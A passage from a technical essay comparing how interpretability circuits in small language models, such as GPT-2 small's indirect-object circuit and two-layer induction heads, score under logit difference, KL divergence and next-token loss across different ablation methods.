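The circuit doesn't have to explain why the model expects a name, because the logit difference doesn't measure that expectation and the averages used in mean ablation preserve it. Switching the target to full next-token loss would remove only the first of these reasons. Under mean ablation, a circuit could still give the right name a fairly high probability with help from the average outputs of ablated heads and from MLPs that the hypothesis doesn't mention.

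### The same circuit, below 0% and above 100%

Miller and colleagues held the circuit and the target fixed and varied the rest of the procedure. The percentage of the logit difference recovered ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of procedural choices.

The most awkward result for the circuit comes from testing its edges. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a graph with particular edges, but they ablated only the heads outside it. Every head inside could still send its output to every later head, including along edges that the graph does not contain, such as those directly from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated these edges too, and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the typical score rose to nearly 150%, about half again as high as the full model's. This procedure is the one that best matches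 the published hypothesis.

Resampling activations from individual three-name prompts, instead of averaging over them, also lowered the score, but the difference was statistically clear only for ablations of whole heads. Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the score in every comparison.

The score also depends on how many three-name prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily with more. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which push the model towards wrong answers. A table in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper gives a logit difference of 2.62 for what appears to be the complete circuit, which would be 74% of the model's value rather than 87%. Different samples of prompts could explain this discrepancy, though that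 is a guess.

The order of the names also matters, and scores are consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits that an automated method extracted from GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's edges. On a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the model, the circuit derived from ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA. The circuit derived from BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. All four scores are poor, but they depended more on the name order in the test prompts than on the name order in the prompts used to derive the circuit.

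Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they took percentages before averaging, for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%.

The variation between prompts is a more serious problem because it remains whichever average is used. The middle half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the mean. They also point out that Wang and colleagues might have chosen different heads and edges if they had used a different procedure.

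### Causal scrubbing on the same target

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing and kept logit difference as the target. The circuit's paths received the original prompt, and everything else received a prompt from the same template with random names.

In the more lenient of two experiments, the hypothesis allowed all the MLPs to take part in any path, as in the original paper, but no heads other than the 26. It also distinguished among a head's three types of input: the queries and keys that determine where it attends, and the values that it copies. The scrubbed model's mean logit difference was 1.854, about 50% of the original model's.

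The stricter experiment preserved only direct connections between the circuit's heads, so MLPs could no longer relay information between them. The rest of the model could still contribute to some of the circuit's inputs, such as the queries of the duplicate-token heads. The mean logit difference was 0.831, about 22% of the original.

Both results varied widely between prompts. Variengien gave standard deviations of 57 percentage points for the 50% and 64 points for the 22%. In logits, the standard deviation was 2.127 in the lenient experiment. (Variengien gave the same 2.127 for the strict one, which does not fit the 64 points and is probably a copying error.) With 100 prompts, the uncertainty of the lenient mean is only about 0.2, so sampling error does not explain the fall from 3.10 to 1.854. But the mean is a poor predictor of the result on a single prompt. If the values roughly follow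 a bell curve, the scrubbed model prefers the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the lenient experiment and on more than one in three in the strict one. The intact model does so on fewer than one in a hundred.

The target was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the fall from 87% to 50% and 22%. Variengien suggested two causes. First, resampling is more destructive than averaging, because it inserts information about the wrong names, while an average inserts almost none. Second, causal scrubbing checks paths as well as heads. In the 87% test, the name movers could read the induction heads' output directly. Causal scrubbing blocks that direct path because, according to the hypothesis, the information should reach the name movers only through the S-inhibition heads.

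Resampling probably accounts for much of the drop, since Zhang and colleagues found that it cut this circuit's normalised score by about a third by itself. The evidence on the shortcuts is less clear. Miller and colleagues also removed connections outside the circuit, and the score went up. Perhaps the effect depends on whether averages or activations from another prompt replace the removed connections, but no experiment described here varies the two factors separately within the full scrubbing procedure.

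Variengien's version was also less strict than causal scrubbing can be. It did not swap activations between prompts that agree on what a head is thought to detect, such as two prompts with the repeated name in the same place. The 50% and 22% therefore reflect which paths carry the information, and testing whether each head does its proposed job could give lower figures. Variengien was unsure how to interpret the numbers, but thought the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for explaining the logit difference, and that many other paths also matter but cannot be described briefly.

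## The indirect-object circuit scored on the whole output

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest comparison of the two kinds of target on the 26-head circuit. On the paper's prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 4.11 and the circuit had 3.24, which is 79% of the model's. The KL divergence of the circuit from the model was 0.44 nats.

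They used 50 prompts from a single template and took replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names. They translated the circuit into 1,041 of the model's roughly 33,000 edges, connecting each head to every head in the groups it is supposed to feed and keeping all the edges between these heads and the MLPs. Wang and colleagues got 87% by averaging activations and ablating whole heads, so the target does not explain any of the gap between 87% and 79%.

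A KL divergence of 0.44 nats means that, on text sampled from the model, the circuit typically gives each token about 64% of the probability the model gives it. A circuit would also get 0.44 if it lowered one token's probability from 49% to 11% and raised all the others in proportion. That is a large change. Circuit A in the worked example, which no longer predicted a name, had a KL divergence only a little higher, at 0.57.

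The drop in the average logit difference can explain very little of the 0.44 nats. If the averages described a single prompt, the right name's share of the two names' probability would fall from 98.4% to 96.2%, which would add at most 0.008 nats. The rest must come from the probability of other words, or from prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is far from its average. The two published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

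### A baseline for the 0.44

Whether 0.44 nats is a good score depends on how far the output would be from the model's with no circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses this baseline to rescale KL divergence, so that 0 is the model with every edge cut and 1 is a perfect match. Khadka used the score to train a reinforcement-learning agent that removes edges from GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the agent's circuit scored 0.96 with 1,123 edges, and the circuit found by Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm scored 0.90 with 211.

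Putting the 0.44 on this scale requires the empty circuit's divergence on the same prompts. A rough estimate is possible because a model with every edge cut produces its output for the corrupted prompt. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 50% on the original prompt and 0.1% on the corrupted prompt, which doesn't contain that name. The empty circuit's divergence is then at least 2.8 nats, and the circuit scores at least 84%. If the second probability is 0.01%, the divergence is at least 3.9 nats and the score at least 89%. On these assumptions, the circuit scores slightly higher on KL divergence than on logit difference, even though 0.44 nats is a substantial error.

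The baseline would be lower with Khadka's corrupted prompts, which change a name so that the other person becomes the answer. The original answer still appears in the corrupted prompt and keeps some probability. If the model gave the two names probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02 on the original prompt and the reverse on the corrupted one, the empty circuit's divergence would be about 2.0 nats. A circuit with a divergence of 0.44 nats would then score 78%, although in practice the 0.44 would change too. A percentage based on KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline in nats and a description of the corrupted prompts.

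### One million pairs of prompts

An average can also hide rare but severe failures. To look for these, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, generated 1,000 original prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts with three names, using the same lists of names, places and objects as Conmy and colleagues. They paired every original prompt with every corrupted one and computed the KL divergence for each of the one million pairs. The prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as in names. In a second evaluation, also of one million pairs, the place and object matched within each pair, as they had in the earlier data.

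| KL divergence in nats | Place and object match | Place and object can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| Median | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| 95th percentile | 1.65 | 7.99 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 10.81 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 14.64 |

The matched results agree reasonably well with the 0.44 that Conmy and colleagues measured. Their mean is 0.15 higher, which is about two standard errors for a sample of 50 prompts. Letting the place and object differ raised the mean almost ninefold.

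Part of that increase could also be due to wording, if the two evaluations used different prompt templates. In each of the ten worst mismatched prompts, two people "went to" a place, while in each of the ten worst matched prompts, they "had a lot of fun" there.

High percentiles are harder to estimate than averages, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many pairs they needed. Their method takes a slightly higher percentile of the sample as an upper bound on the true one, for example the sample's 99.5th percentile for the true 99th. With n independent pairs, a target percentile p and a margin ε, the bound is the k-th smallest value in the sample, where k is (p + ε) × n rounded up. It holds if at most k − 1 of the pairs fall below the true percentile:

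Pr(bound holds) = Pr(X ≤ k − 1), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p.

The bound on the 99th percentile, with a margin of half a percentage point, is 95% reliable with 1,049 independent pairs. The million mismatched pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. Counting them cautiously as 1,000 independent pairs gives a reliability of 93%. The maximum has no such guarantee, since it is only the worst pair observed.

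### "Tiffany" and "them"

The pair with the highest KL divergence, 14.64 nats, has the original prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The replacement activations came from "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The three most probable tokens, with their logits, were:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Tiffany (19.60) | the (14.24) | Sean (13.91) |
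| Circuit | them (17.16) | the (16.74) | Daniel (15.45) |

The model makes Tiffany about 300 times as probable as Sean. The circuit's output looks like a continuation of the corrupted prompt, in which Daniel could plausibly give a drink to "them" (Samuel and Adam).

The KL divergence has three parts: the total probability of the two names, the choice between them, and the distribution over everything else. The circuit clearly fails on the first part. Tiffany and Sean both rank below Daniel in the circuit's output, so together they have less than 17% of the probability. If the full model gives them 95%, this part contributes at least 1.5 nats.

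The top three tokens don't show whether the circuit also failed at the choice between the names, because neither name is among them. A divergence of 14.64 implies that the circuit gave Tiffany a probability of about one in two million or less. If it gave Sean the same probability, nearly all of the divergence comes from the names' total probability, and the circuit's logit difference is zero. If it gave Sean 5%, only about 3 nats come from the total and almost 12 come from the choice, and the logit difference is about −12. The third part contributes little in either case because the model gives other words so little probability.

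Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent, however. With another corrupted prompt, the same sentence about Tiffany has a reported divergence of 14.03 nats, yet Tiffany is the circuit's third most probable token, at about a sixth of the probability of "them". In two more of the ten worst pairs, the right name is the circuit's top token, yet the reported divergences are 13.50 and 13.35. Even if the whole remaining vocabulary tied with it, a token with a logit this close to the top could not have a probability below about one in 50,000, which corresponds to a loss of 10.8 nats. Divergences above 13 are therefore practically impossible. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso obtained the top tokens in a separate run, so perhaps the two runs differed in some setting. This makes the mismatched results, particularly the 14.64, less reliable. The logits in the matched list are compatible with the reported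 divergences.

Six of the ten worst mismatched prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, these two again did especially badly in the high percentiles. They suspect that components outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. But in all ten pairs, the right answer is also a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only names usually given to men. Four of the ten use the same sentence, so we can't tell from this list which pattern matters.

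The failures among matched pairs are different. In the worst one listed, Jacob gives a necklace to someone, and the model predicts "Stephen" with a logit of 17.77, followed by "the" at 14.43 and "his" at 14.32. The circuit predicts "Jacob" at 20.96, followed by "the" at 14.43 and "his" at 14.27. The logits for "the" and "his" are almost the same, but the circuit picks the wrong person. Its logit difference is below −6.6, while the model's is above 3.4, so a score based on logit difference would also have detected this error. In all ten of the worst matched pairs, the circuit repeats the giver's name. In three of them, the corrupted prompt also contains that name, which may have contributed to the error.

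These errors count against the circuit whichever behaviour it is meant to explain, because its whole purpose is to choose between the two names. But they are the worst cases from a million pairs, and the KL percentiles do not measure how often the circuit picks the wrong name.

### What the corrupted prompt supplies

Ablated components can still carry the information that the corrupted prompt shares with the original, because their activations are resampled from the corrupted prompt. If both prompts end in "gave a necklace to", these components can still transmit that the object is a necklace and that a recipient comes next. This is probably why the logits of "the" and "his" barely changed in the example with Jacob and Stephen, where the circuit only had to supply the name.

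If the corrupted sentence is about a drink in the garden, the circuit also has to supply the effects of the place and object. For example, in one prompt the model's second most likely next word after "gave a kiss to" is "her", and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the object "the keys" made GPT-2 small fail to produce the name on nearly every prompt. An object can change the total probability of the two names and the distribution over the other words without changing the choice between the names.

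How much this matters depends on the target quantity. If the basketball affects both names' logits equally, a circuit could lose all information about it and still recover the full logit difference, but its KL divergence would rise. Matched pairs make KL divergence behave more like logit difference because they supply much of the distribution that logit difference ignores.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mismatched pairs with three arguments. The explanation by Wang and colleagues involves detecting, suppressing and copying names, none of which depends on the place or the object. A model doesn't need the additional information to complete the task. And the corrupted prompts still follow the same narrow template, so they are hardly exotic.

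The first two arguments are sound if the task is to choose between two names. Then swapping the garden for the house should leave the choice unchanged, and a large change would be evidence against the circuit. But the evaluation measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, and information that is irrelevant to the choice can still affect the probabilities of "the", "her" and "them". Wang and colleagues claimed to explain why the model prefers one name to the other. A circuit could fully support that claim and still have a high KL divergence on mismatched pairs.

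The objection doesn't fully account for the result. In the Tiffany example, the circuit gave "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt, more probability than either name in the original, and the need to know about basketballs does not explain that. Scoring the mismatched pairs by logit difference would separate the two issues. If the score stayed near 79%, the high KL divergence would mostly reflect parts of the prediction that the circuit was never meant to cover. A much lower score would cast doubt on the circuit's explanation of how the model chooses between the names.

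### Constants chosen to do the least damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) attributes the damage from replacing an activation to two sources, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label. If it loses information about which input it received, a sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. If it receives the activation from the other input, it is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. "Daniel" in the Tiffany example looks like spoofing.

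Optimal ablation tries to keep deletion and reduce spoofing. Its learned constant for a component is:

a* = the value of a that minimises mean KL(M(x)‖M(x with a in place of the activation))

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant in it. Li and Janson find the constants by gradient descent, which might not reach the minimum.

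They searched for circuits on the indirect-object task separately for each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the KL divergence under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with activations from the same sentence with unrelated names, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with activations from an arbitrary prompt for the task. The divergence was therefore nearly six times as high with an arbitrary prompt as with a matching sentence. Their arbitrary prompts could come from other templates and have different lengths, so they differed from the original far more than the mismatched pairs of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did.

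How the hand-found circuit compares with those found by search also depends on the ablation method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other three methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that Wang and colleagues had found roughly the right components, and that the older methods score their circuit worse because of spoofing.

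That is plausible, but the constants may also contribute. Like the averages in mean ablation, a constant can't supply the answer, but it can make it more likely that the model predicts some name. The optimiser will favour such constants because they reduce the KL divergence. The constants, rather than the circuit, would then account for much of the reduction in the first part of the divergence, which concerns the total probability of the names. Li and Janson warn that the method could activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task.

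Which ablation gives the circuit the highest score also seems to depend on the target. With logit difference as the target, Zhang and colleagues scored this circuit slightly higher under mean ablation than under optimal ablation. With KL divergence, optimal ablation should give the higher score, provided that the optimiser works well, because its constants minimise that divergence.

### Low divergence with half the logit difference

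Next-token loss is an awkward target for this task because the prompts come from templates and have no actual next word. If the right name is treated as the next token, a circuit can get a lower loss than the full model by leaving out the heads that make that name less likely. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence partly for this reason, since the full model's divergence from itself is zero and no circuit can score lower. KL divergence also takes fewer prompts to estimate.

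Circuits that choose the right name equally often can differ widely in how well they match the model's full next-token distribution. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran an automated search on the unmodified GPT-2 small and found circuits with a median of 256 edges, which contained 25 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, along with 36 others. These circuits chose the right name on about 95% of prompts and had a KL divergence of 0.50 nats from the original output. Senthil Kumar then alternated between removing edges and training a small add-on to the model's weights so that the remaining edges reproduced the original output. The resulting circuits had a median of 58 edges and the same accuracy, but their KL divergence was 0.056 nats, about one ninth as large. This does not show that the unmodified model contains a better circuit, because the weights changed and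 the training minimised KL divergence directly.

A circuit can also have a low KL divergence but recover only part of the logit difference. In a coarser version of the experiment, which treated each attention layer as a single component, a 13-edge circuit in the retrained GPT-2 had a KL divergence of 0.079 from the original model and 0.025 from the retrained one, but recovered 58% of the logit difference. Circuit B in the worked example had almost the same combination.

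In the same experiment, a circuit in the language model Llama-3.2-1B recovered 95% of the logit difference with a KL divergence of 0.217, while one in the larger Llama-3.2-3B recovered 58% with a KL divergence of 0.067. The circuits aren't directly comparable because they belong to different models, but logit difference and KL divergence would rank them in opposite orders.

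## Induction heads scored by next-token loss

Next-token loss suits induction better than the indirect-object task because ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, each with a real continuation. In 2022, Redwood Research used this loss to test the textbook explanation of induction in a small language model, and the explanation recovered 35% of the loss.

### Keys, queries and values

Induction means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before, so after A B … A, the model predicts B. Suppose "Mr. Dursley" appears early in a story and the text has now reached "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley".

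An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight that position i gives to position j is

attention(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m), where the sum runs over every position m up to i.

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and writes the result to the residual stream. To continue "Durs" with "ley", it has to attend to the earlier "ley" because "Durs" came before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that a single head can't do this because the attention score depends only on what the two positions contain, and the position of "ley" at first contains nothing about the token before it. An earlier head has to put that information there.

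The textbook account therefore needs two layers. In the first, a previous-token head attends from "ley" back to "urs" and records at the position of "ley" that "urs" came before it. In the second, an induction head matches the current "urs" to that record and copies "ley" into the prediction. The account claims that the induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head, its queries only from the embedding of the current token (the token's vector before any layer has added to it), and its values only from the embedding of the token it copies.

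### A gap of 0.053 nats

Redwood Research tested a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first.

They used passages of 300 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the loss only where the last token of the context was on a list of tokens for which induction tends to help. To build the list, they compared two simple predictors. One knows only how often B follows A in general, a probability p₀. The other adjusts this for what has happened earlier in the passage:

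ln [p(B) / (1 − p(B))] = ln [p₀(B) / (1 − p₀(B))] + β(m − n)

Here m is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, n is the number followed by something else, and β is a constant. A token A went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after A was lower by at least a small margin. The selection did not depend on the token that actually came next, so it includes passages in which A returns and B does not follow.

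The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these positions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on another passage, the loss rose to 0.213. All the percentages refer to this gap:

loss recovered = 100% × (0.213 − L) / 0.053

A score of 35% thus corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

At 0% on this scale, the model still works, because the other six heads in the second layer and the direct path from the first layer to the output run normally. A hypothesis that recovers 100% would explain what the two induction heads contribute, but not how the rest of the model keeps the loss down to 0.213 or why a loss of 0.160 remains. A worse baseline would also give the same hypothesis a much higher score. If 0% corresponded to a loss of 1 nat, the textbook account would recover 96%.

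The gap also doesn't measure exactly how much the heads contribute, because resampling can do extra damage and the remaining heads can compensate. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on a synthetic task of matching images to labels. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy by itself, and so did the other seven without it. A test that only removed the strongest head would therefore suggest that it contributes almost nothing.

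### From 35% to 91%, and back to 86%

The researchers tested the claims separately before combining them. For the induction heads' values, they used the token embeddings from the real passage but took the first layer's output from another passage. This recovered 90% of the gap.

The test of the keys was stricter, since only the previous-token head could supply information from the real passage, and only about the token immediately before. Its attention pattern came from the other passage, so it could not adapt to the real one, and the score was 79%. For the queries, the researchers kept only the current token's embedding, which recovered 51%. With all three restrictions, the score was 35%.

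| Hypothesis | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Let keys and queries use the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| 3. Run four first-layer heads without restrictions | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Simplify three of those heads and restrict the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

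The combined score is close to the product of the other three in every row. For the textbook account, 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 is 0.36. Modest errors in the three inputs can therefore compound into a poor combined score.

Redwood Research did not find the 35% very surprising. Some of the people who first described induction heads guessed roughly the right figure when the researchers told them about the experiment, so they evidently already saw the textbook account as a simplification.

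Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. This transforms the token's representation in a predictable way, and an induction head could learn to use the transformed version along with the original embedding. Some heads other than the previous-token head may also attend to the previous token on average. For the first refinement, the researchers therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from another passage so that only their typical behaviour could affect the score. The score for the queries rose from 51% to 76%, and the combined score rose to 62%.

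The second refinement allows longer matches. If the text contains X A B and later X A, two tokens match instead of one, which is better evidence that B will follow. Keys and queries can use the current token and the two before it. The researchers tried other selections of positions, and this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the benefit. The refinement brought the combined score to 76%.

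For some first-layer heads, however, the average attention pattern poorly describes what the head does in any particular passage. Two of these heads, and to a lesser extent a third, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in an article, such a head splits its attention among all occurrences of the word. Averaged over many passages, its attention is mostly on the current token, with much of the rest spread thinly over the text because the copies can be anywhere. In the third refinement, the researchers ran these three heads and the previous-token head normally when computing keys and queries, and the combined score was 91%.

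They nevertheless preferred the fourth version, at 86%. The third gets its high score partly by letting four heads pass on any information at all, so it makes few claims that could turn out wrong. A hypothesis that included the whole model would recover 100% and explain nothing. The fourth version instead says what the three same-token heads do. At this point in the model, all copies of a token have identical embeddings, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" has the same effect as attending to the current one. The researchers split each head's output into two parts:

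actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + remainder

For the queries, they took the first part from the real passage and the rest from the other one. The score fell only from 98% to 97%, which is good evidence for this description of the heads. The keys went back to the restricted version from the second refinement, with a score of 91% instead of 97%, and this accounts for most of the overall drop from 91% to 86%.

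A fifth version reversed part of that drop. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it tends to skip the apostrophe, and it often behaves unusually after "a" or "an". The researchers used a few rules based on such cases to classify positions as typical or atypical, and swapped attention patterns only between positions of the same type. The score for the keys rose to 94% and the combined score to 89%. They considered the rules clearly incomplete, since "a" and "to" both count as atypical but affect the head in different ways.

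### Why ordinary text is hard on a simple account

Loss depends on the exact probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so an induction head has to identify the token that followed the current token earlier in the text and raise its probability by the right amount. The right amount depends on the context, since a repeated "urs" is almost certainly part of "Dursley", but a repeated "New" could continue in many ways.

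Suppose half of all repeats are long matches, after which B follows 90% of the time, and half are chance repeats, after which B follows 30% of the time. A model that tells them apart and gives B exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 nats in predicting whether B comes next. A circuit that uses only the last token can't distinguish the two cases. It does best by giving B 60% every time, for a loss of 0.67 nats. If the model without its induction heads would give B 10%, this baseline has a loss of 1.42 nats, and the circuit recovers 79% of the gap between the baseline and the full model.

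The logit difference here compares B with an unrelated token D, which always gets a hundredth of the remaining probability. It averages 5.28 for the model and 5.01 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 95% of the model's logit difference, or 91% after subtracting the baseline's. The circuit gives B too little probability after long matches and too much after chance repeats. These errors largely cancel in the average logit difference, but both increase the loss.

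The real model also goes beyond exact matches. One of the first-layer heads that attend to copies of the same token also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which might help with patterns of related words. Larger models seem to have separate heads for this. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads did not change the model's accuracy at giving synonyms, although that accuracy was already low. In Pythia, the two functions appear partly fused.

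The choice of target is probably not the only reason for the 35% score. Causal scrubbing, the method behind these tests, controls each path into the induction heads. It also gave the indirect-object circuit low scores, 50% and 22%, with logit difference as the target. Even if the induction circuit had to explain only B's lead over one wrong token, its score would still fall if resampling sent the induction head's attention to the wrong place.

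### Path patching on every token

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested the account again on what appears to be the same model. They extended path patching to hypotheses about any set of paths from input to output. The paths that matter according to the hypothesis receive the real text, and all the remaining paths receive a single different text. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web documents, without filtering the tokens.

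They also changed the score. With H for the patched model, M for the intact one and B for the model with both induction heads resampled,

proportion explained = 100% × [1 − mean |L(H) − L(M)| / mean |L(B) − L(M)|]

Because this score takes the absolute difference on each token before averaging, errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

One article in the data mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction, so it has a high loss on "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss is lower on "Jazz" but higher on tokens where induction gives the right answer. Averaging the plain losses makes these two differences offset each other, even though weaker induction causes both.

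Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe a case in which cancellation is useful. If the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, a model may favour the animal whose name is more common. Adding the same questions with "smaller" makes this bias cancel out on average, so an explanation of the model's knowledge about animals doesn't have to include it. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

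With the stricter score, the textbook account explained 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. When tested separately, it explained 64.1% for the values, 53.3% for the keys and 48.7% for the queries. Refinements similar to Redwood's raised the combined score to 48.6% by allowing for what the first-layer heads do with the token at a given position, and to 55.2% by allowing for a window of three tokens.

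To find what was still missing, the researchers coloured each token in sample texts by how much the patched model's loss on it differed from the original's. The patched model often did worse on names that had appeared before, including where the text was not repeating an earlier sequence. They concluded that one of the two induction heads also uses a cruder rule, which they named parroting: a token that has appeared is more likely to appear again. The head can do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens tend to recur, whatever the current token is. Adding the paths for parroting brought the score to 73.5%.

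The explanation includes parroting, which isn't part of induction, because the researchers asked what the two heads contribute to the loss on all text, and heads can have more than one function. Someone who used only repeated sequences and a logit difference between two candidate tokens could easily have missed it.

The 28.2% and Redwood's 35% are not directly comparable, since the tokens, the score and the precise claim about the keys all differ. On Redwood's selection of tokens, the three-token account had an average absolute error of 0.219 nats against a baseline of 0.907, so it explained 76%. Redwood Research got the same figure for a similar account using plain average losses. This rough comparison suggests that the choice of tokens may matter more here than whether the score lets errors cancel.

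That conclusion is tentative because some of the published numbers are inconsistent. For all tokens, the same table gives an error of 0.244 and a baseline of 0.432, which would make the score 44% instead of the reported 55.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives the baseline as 0.702. The 0.907 is also hard to reconcile with Redwood's losses. Because losses are never negative, the average absolute difference between two sets of losses can't exceed the sum of their averages, and 0.160 plus 0.213 is 0.373. Perhaps Redwood averaged over all positions and counted the excluded ones as zero, which would shrink every average loss by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

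### The nearest tests by logit difference

No published test appears to score the three claims together by logit difference, on this model or a comparable one. Other work on the two-layer model uses different targets. Conmy and colleagues searched it for an induction circuit by minimising KL divergence, measured only at the second B in sequences of the form A B … A B. When they scored the resulting circuits by the negative log-probability of the right token instead, the curves looked very similar. Their selection leaves out cases like "Newport Jazz", where A returns but B does not. Shi and colleagues also used the log-probability of the right token. They found that the induction circuit did better than the indirect-object circuit, passing the tests of independence and minimality, but was not equivalent to the full model.

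*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test by logit difference. Most of the models tested are hybrids, which combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers or with attention limited to a short window. The prompts have the form A B … C D … A, and the score is the logit of B minus the logit of D. The researchers first lowered the score by corrupting the information about A that an earlier layer stores at the position of B. Then they restored only the key at that position. In five models, including the released model Qwen3.5-4B, this recovered 83% to 100% of the drop in score. Restoring the value or the query instead had almost no effect.

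They repeated the experiment with loss as the target in three cases and recovered between 80.5% and 100.5%. The target seems to make little difference here, although no case used both targets on the same model and layers.

In some cases these percentages are much higher than the 79% for Redwood's keys, but they measure something different. Cheng and colleagues damaged the information about the preceding token and showed that this information affects the output through the key. Redwood kept that information intact, removed everything else from the keys, and measured how much of the loss was recovered. Cheng and colleagues' experiment can give 100% even if the key also contains other important information.

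Another of their experiments suggests that it does. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", the word before each city is the same, so a key based on that word alone can't distinguish the cities. They trained a small model on prompts of this kind and varied how many preceding tokens could influence the key. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 100% when those tokens included the name. This supports the longer matches that both teams had to add to the textbook account.

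*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides further evidence on the keys, using accuracy as the target. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy on synthetic induction prompts to zero in the language models Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, but accuracy was only 4% and 1% to begin with. In a third model, OLMoE, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 1.3%.

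The textbook account was weakest on the queries, and the one relevant result measured by logit difference looks quite different. Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads that influence GPT-2 small's induction heads. Two previous-token heads affected the logit difference through the keys, but no head had a significant effect through the queries. This may be because GPT-2 small is a different model, and redundant heads could also hide each other's effects. The prompts may also explain the result. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma. Only the name itself matches, so the queries have little opportunity to use longer matches, which the textbook account leaves out.

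## Docstring and greater-than circuits

Conmy and colleagues also scored the published docstring and greater-than circuits, each by KL divergence and by the measure its discoverers had used. The docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, matches its model poorly on both measures, while the greater-than circuit, which completes years, does well on both. Both are still common test cases. *PAHQ* (2025), for example, runs automated searches on them with either KL divergence or the task's own measure as the target.

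### Naming the next argument

A docstring is text at the top of a Python function that explains what it does. One common style describes the function's arguments in order, one per line, and each line starts with ":param" and the argument's name. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how a small language model predicts these names. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, and its training data included Python code. On ordinary examples, it gave the right name about 75% of the time.

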